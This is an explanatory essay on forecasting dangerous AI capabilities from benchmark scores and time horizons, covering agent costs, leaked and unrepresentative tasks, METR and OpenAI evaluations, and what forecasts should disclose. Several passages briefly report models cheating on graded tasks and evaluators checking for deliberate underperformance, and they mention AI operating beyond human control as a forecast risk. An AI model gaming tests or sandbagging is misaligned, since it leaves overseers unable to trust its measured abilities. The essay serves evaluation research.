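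Comparing agent costs with wages also assumes that a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Ben West, who co-led the original time-horizon study, called this an implausible simplification in the discussion thread with Ord. If long projects are worth more per hour than short ones, companies may pay for agents even as their hourly cost rises.

A well-funded attacker may not care whether an agent costs more than a human's wages. Suppose an attack would cost $50,000 in tokens, and a specialist would do the same work for $2,000. If token prices fell fivefold each year, a company that could hire the specialist would wait about two years for the agent to become as cheap. An attacker who expects to gain $1 million and can't find a willing specialist could use the agent immediately. Later price cuts would matter because many more people could then afford the attack.

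METR's risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why it can be reasonable to ignore cost when forecasting danger. METR extrapolated the time horizons of OpenAI's models to a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the two dangers it was considering, AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that operates beyond human control. It set no limit on what such an agent could cost. If the agent turned out to be too expensive to run, the forecast would have overstated the danger, which is safer than understating it.

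Costs could still slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, because even governments and AI companies have limited budgets. In February 2026, Ord suggested that METR's horizons might keep rising that year partly through higher spending, and expected an appreciable slowdown in AI progress from 2027. Forecasters can prepare for this by recording how much each new horizon cost to reach. If most of the recent gains disappear at constant spending, forecasters should expect slower growth once budgets stop rising. But they shouldn't subtract the gains that well-funded users can already buy.

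## Correcting a risk forecast for leaked or unrepresentative tasks

A forecast that accounts for the cost of agents can still misjudge their abilities, because the test tasks may have leaked or may differ too much from the harmful work being forecast. Both problems tend to make the forecast predict danger too early, but they need different corrections.

### From a score to a claim about harm

A forecast of dangerous capabilities usually takes four steps:

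1. Evaluators run several generations of agents on a set of tasks and record their **scores**.
2. The forecaster fits a **trend** to the scores, often after converting them to time horizons.
3. Someone chooses a **threshold**, such as a horizon of one month of human work, and the trend gives the date when agents will reach it.
4. The forecaster makes a **claim about real harm**, for example that an agent past the threshold could carry out an attack that now takes a skilled team.

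Leaked tasks can inflate agents' scores. Without a held-out set, forecasters have no clean score for comparison, so they don't notice the error and it carries through to the forecast date. Unrepresentative tasks instead undermine the claim about harm. Even if every score is accurate and agents reach the threshold on time, they may be unable to do the harmful work. Testing agents on new tasks of the same kind can expose a leak, but it can't show whether the tasks resemble an attack.

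### How far a leak moves the date

Suppose the best agent has a measured 50% horizon of 16 hours, and horizons double every four months. The threshold is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months.

Evaluators then test the agents on private tasks and find that leaks had doubled every horizon. The best agent's true horizon is 8 hours. The doubling time is still four months, because halving every horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged. Agents need one more doubling than originally forecast, so the corrected date is four months later. In general, if leaks multiply every horizon by *L* and the doubling time is *D*, the forecast is too early by *D* × log₂ *L*.

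Leaks are unlikely to inflate every model's horizon equally. No model can train on a benchmark before it exists, so the oldest models in a trend are often unaffected, while newer ones have had more chances to learn the answers. Suppose leaks didn't inflate horizons two years ago, but the inflation has since grown steadily to a factor of two. Measured horizons doubled six times in those 24 months, but one doubling came from leaks, so true horizons doubled five times, or once every 4.8 months.

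| | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Leaks doubled every horizon | 8 hours | 4 months | 17.5 months |
| Leaks grew to a factor of two over two years | 8 hours | 4.8 months | 21 months |

An error in the slope also shifts the forecast more when the threshold is further away. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the growing leak makes the forecast 10.4 months too early instead of 7.5.

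A moderate leak can double a horizon. On a typical success curve (*β* = 0.86), this happens when the leak raises the success rate on 8-hour tasks from 50% to 64%, assuming it improves the odds of success equally at every task length. A leak that raises the rate to 60% makes the horizon 60% longer and moves the forecast date by 2.7 months. An evaluator with 300 public and 100 private tasks could easily miss a ten-point gap between the success rates on the two sets.

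Testing only the newest model on private tasks corrects the forecast's estimate of current performance, but leaves the estimated rate of improvement uncorrected. To correct that rate, evaluators also have to run older models on the same private tasks, if providers still offer those models.

Other errors can distort a trend in the same way. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026). A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, so it would move the date in the example by a little over a month, plus any shift from the change in slope.

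### Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives forecasts for three agent benchmarks: SWE-benchVerified; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

Their method goes from a model's release date to its Elo rating, and from the rating to a benchmark score. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For leading models, the rating rises in a straight line with the release date:

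Elo = *c* × date + *d*.

The benchmark score then follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × Elo + *b*)).

Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Predicting through Elo ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Using a combined score from several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2, but those scores were harder to get for leading models. The trial was fairly easy because the benchmarks mostly tested question answering and some predictions were for only two months ahead, compared with almost a year for the agent forecasts.

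The researchers made separate forecasts for weakly and strongly tuned agents. For the weakly tuned forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the strongly tuned forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no public leaderboard results, so it has only a weakly tuned forecast.

| Benchmark | Weak tuning, January 2026 | Strong tuning, January 2026 | 90% with weak tuning | 90% with strong tuning (95% interval) |
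|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | not applicable | not applicable |

For RE-Bench, the forecast date for agents to match the experts was about December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of nearly eight years is too wide for most planning.

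On SWE-bench Verified, the strong forecast was about six points too high. OpenAI reported in late February 2026 that the best score was 80.9%. That error is smaller than the method's typical error in the trial. The weak forecast was probably too low, since Bjarnason and colleagues later measured 63.5% for a single attempt by Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for the growing use of long reasoning.

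A forecast can predict scores fairly accurately and still be wrong about ability. The curve was based on the assumption that a perfect agent would score 100%, but an agent that failed all the benchmark's faulty tasks could have scored at most about 84%. Memorised answers raised scores, by perhaps six points for GPT-5.2. The two errors partly cancelled out, and no one could have detected either from the forecast alone.

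The separate forecasts were still useful because they showed the effect of the largest choice in the forecast, which was how much tuning to assume. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple scaffold scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified and the best public one scored 62.2%. Assuming strong tuning made the forecast date for reaching 90% almost two years earlier.

On Cybench, strong tuning added only 11 points and brought the forecast date forward by six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had yet tried to tune agents for it. If so, the strong forecast for Cybench probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified may be too high, because some of the best scaffolds contained knowledge about the benchmark. Without held-out tasks, we cannot tell how much of the 29-point gain would carry over to other software.

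### What time horizons leave out

Forecasts based on time horizons can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from 14 January 2026. At that time, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

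Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks and METR had few harder ones to find its limits. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

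METR had written in a note that January that the 50% horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, and that it doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some work needs a success rate above 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

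The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating graphical programs than for software tasks, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. That is a difference of five to seven doublings, so a forecaster who used software horizons to predict an attack that depends on operating such programs could be years too early.

AI companies can also train models on the kinds of tasks that a program can grade, so models tend to be better at these tasks than at similar work without an automatic grader. METR notes that avoiding this would require more realistic graded tasks than the AI companies themselves can make. Keeping the test tasks private does not solve the problem, because a model can still train on thousands of similar ones.

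METR has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. When tasks range from seconds to many hours, an error that affects all of them equally hardly changes the doubling time. The longest tasks are the weak point, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, recent progress will look faster or slower than it was.

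Extrapolating to months or years is harder still. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve other people. METR says it isn't clear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could work without a manager. The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. In one model of AI timelines, changing the assumption about how much harder each successive doubling gets moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

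### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on tasks that employees give them. These tasks have some of the advantages of a held-out set because they were never part of a public benchmark.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers OpenAI's use of agents in its own research. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, succeeded at 79% of training-run checks, and failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to how agents will do on any one of them.

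*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's data. Either gap is a little over five doublings, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so the extrapolated growth rate may be wrong as well.

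Naam's comparison is probably the best evidence that benchmark forecasts can cause false alarms, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Its long horizons were converted from scores on a general index of AI capability rather than measured by METR, and the conversion has its own error. The 80% success level is also a strict standard for real work, because no agent could reach it if a quarter of the tasks were impossible or too vague to complete. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks, and Naam replies in an addendum.

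METR has started to test less tidy work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nonetheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but there is not yet enough data to fit a trend.

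### How the scores enter risk decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it described the ability to do software engineering without human help as a key part of the framework's "Medium" level for model autonomy.

Two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that flawed tests can distort a safety case, the argument that a model is safe to release. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. The best public score had risen from 23.3% at launch to 80.3% eight months later, and an S-shaped curve through those two scores would reach 90% about two and a half months after that. A forecaster using this curve would have been predicting success on many tasks whose results meant little.

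OpenAI has responded partly by paying for private tasks. It cites GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals and whose answers trained reviewers grade.

When METR measures time horizons, it chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then runs the agent six times per task on a separate, larger test set. For open models, it uses only providers that agree not to keep data, so that its private tasks don't leak. It also uses language models and keyword searches to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. These steps guard against leaks and overfitting the scaffold, but they don't make the tasks more like real work, because the development and test sets come from the same suite.

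Some evidence has to come from the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Access to the model's reasoning revealed many cases of cheating, which can raise a score, and suggested that the model was not deliberately doing badly, which can lower one.

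In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Readers can check their modelling, but not much of the evidence behind METR's estimate, which is its most important input.

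### Which way each flaw pushes a forecast

The table shows the usual effect of each flaw on its own. "Too steep" means that progress looks faster than it is.

| Flaw | Measured level | Measured trend | Forecast of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks that affect all models equally | Too high | Unchanged | Too early |
| Leaks that affect newer models more | Too high | Too steep | Too early, increasingly so for distant thresholds |
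| Scaffold fitted to the test tasks | Too high | Too steep if fitting increases over time | Too early |
| Tests that reject correct work | Too low | Too shallow near the top of the scale | Too late |
| Tests that accept wrong work | Too high | Either way | Usually too early |
| Weak tuning or a low spending limit | Too low | Too shallow if newer models gain more from tuning or spending | Too late |
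| Tidy, automatically graded tasks | Too high for messy work | Too steep if training helps graded work most | Too early |
| Human times longer than an expert needs | Too high | Little change if the error is equal at all lengths | Too early |
| Failed human attempts left out | Too low | Little change | Too late |
| Too few hard tasks | Very uncertain | Unreliable for recent models | Either way |

Some of these effects have been measured. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would lengthen METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. AISI's higher spending limit lengthened the 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings.

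Corrections to a horizon multiply, so they add when expressed in doublings. If leaks had doubled a horizon and a low spending limit had cut it to a quarter, the true horizon would be one doubling longer than measured. They can be combined only if they come from the same kind of task. Naam's five doublings, for example, concern office research, so they can't meaningfully be subtracted from AISI's cyber results.

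### False alarms and missed ones

People who worry about false alarms can cite Naam's comparison, the memorised SWE-bench answers and METR's own warning about gradable tasks. A false alarm can delay a useful product or lead a government to pass a bad law, and it makes the next warning less credible. Others worry about missed alarms and can cite Cotra's forecast, Pimpale and colleagues' weak series and AISI's results. If a forecast misses a dangerous ability, people may not learn of it until someone uses it in an attack.

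The right correction depends on the danger. Many cyberattackers can keep retrying, much like an agent in a graded test. They can also fit a scaffold to a particular target, so a heavily tuned agent may be a realistic model of the threat. Memorised answers inflate test scores and won't help attackers against a new target, but the larger known error is a low spending limit in the test, which understates the risk. For these attacks, missed alarms are therefore a more serious worry than false ones.

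There is a stronger case that claims AI will soon run its own research are false alarms. Research involves choosing problems and judging results that no program can grade, and benchmark scores seem to carry over least to this kind of work. Even so, Cotra's experience is a reason not to assume that every steep trend is misleading.

When tasks may be leaked or unrepresentative, evaluators should treat the highest credible score, obtained with strong tuning and generous spending, as a reason to investigate rather than raise or lower the whole forecast. They can then run the same agent, with the same spending, on private tasks chosen to resemble the feared event. If the agent fails, and the private tasks are sound and numerous enough, the high score was probably a false alarm. This test costs far less than delaying a release for months, and it avoids dismissing a high score merely because it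 might be inflated.

### What a forecast should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to redo the forecast with different assumptions:

- **The claim:** the harmful act, the threshold, and the reason for thinking that an agent past the threshold could do it.
- **The tasks:** where they came from, when they became public, and how many are private. Give separate public and private scores for old models as well as new ones.
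- **The agents:** the scaffold, the tasks used to tune it, and results with both weak and strong tuning.
- **Spending:** the limit per run, and whether scores were still rising when runs reached it.
- **Grading:** the share of tasks known to be faulty, and how many results changed after checks for cheating.
- **Human times:** how many the evaluators measured and how many they estimated, especially for the longest tasks.
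- **The fit:** the individual results behind each horizon. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with time horizons, so readers can see whether human time really predicts what AI finds difficult.
- **Real work:** any evidence of how agents do outside the benchmark, including how people chose the tasks.
- **Withheld evidence:** what the evaluators saw but could not publish, and which conclusions depend on it. METR's report on Anthropic includes a table of this kind.
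- **The date:** a range, with the date recalculated for each major correction, and a day on which to check the forecast.

Pimpale et al. and Cotra gave dates and ranges for their forecasts, so people could see within about a year where the forecasts had gone wrong.
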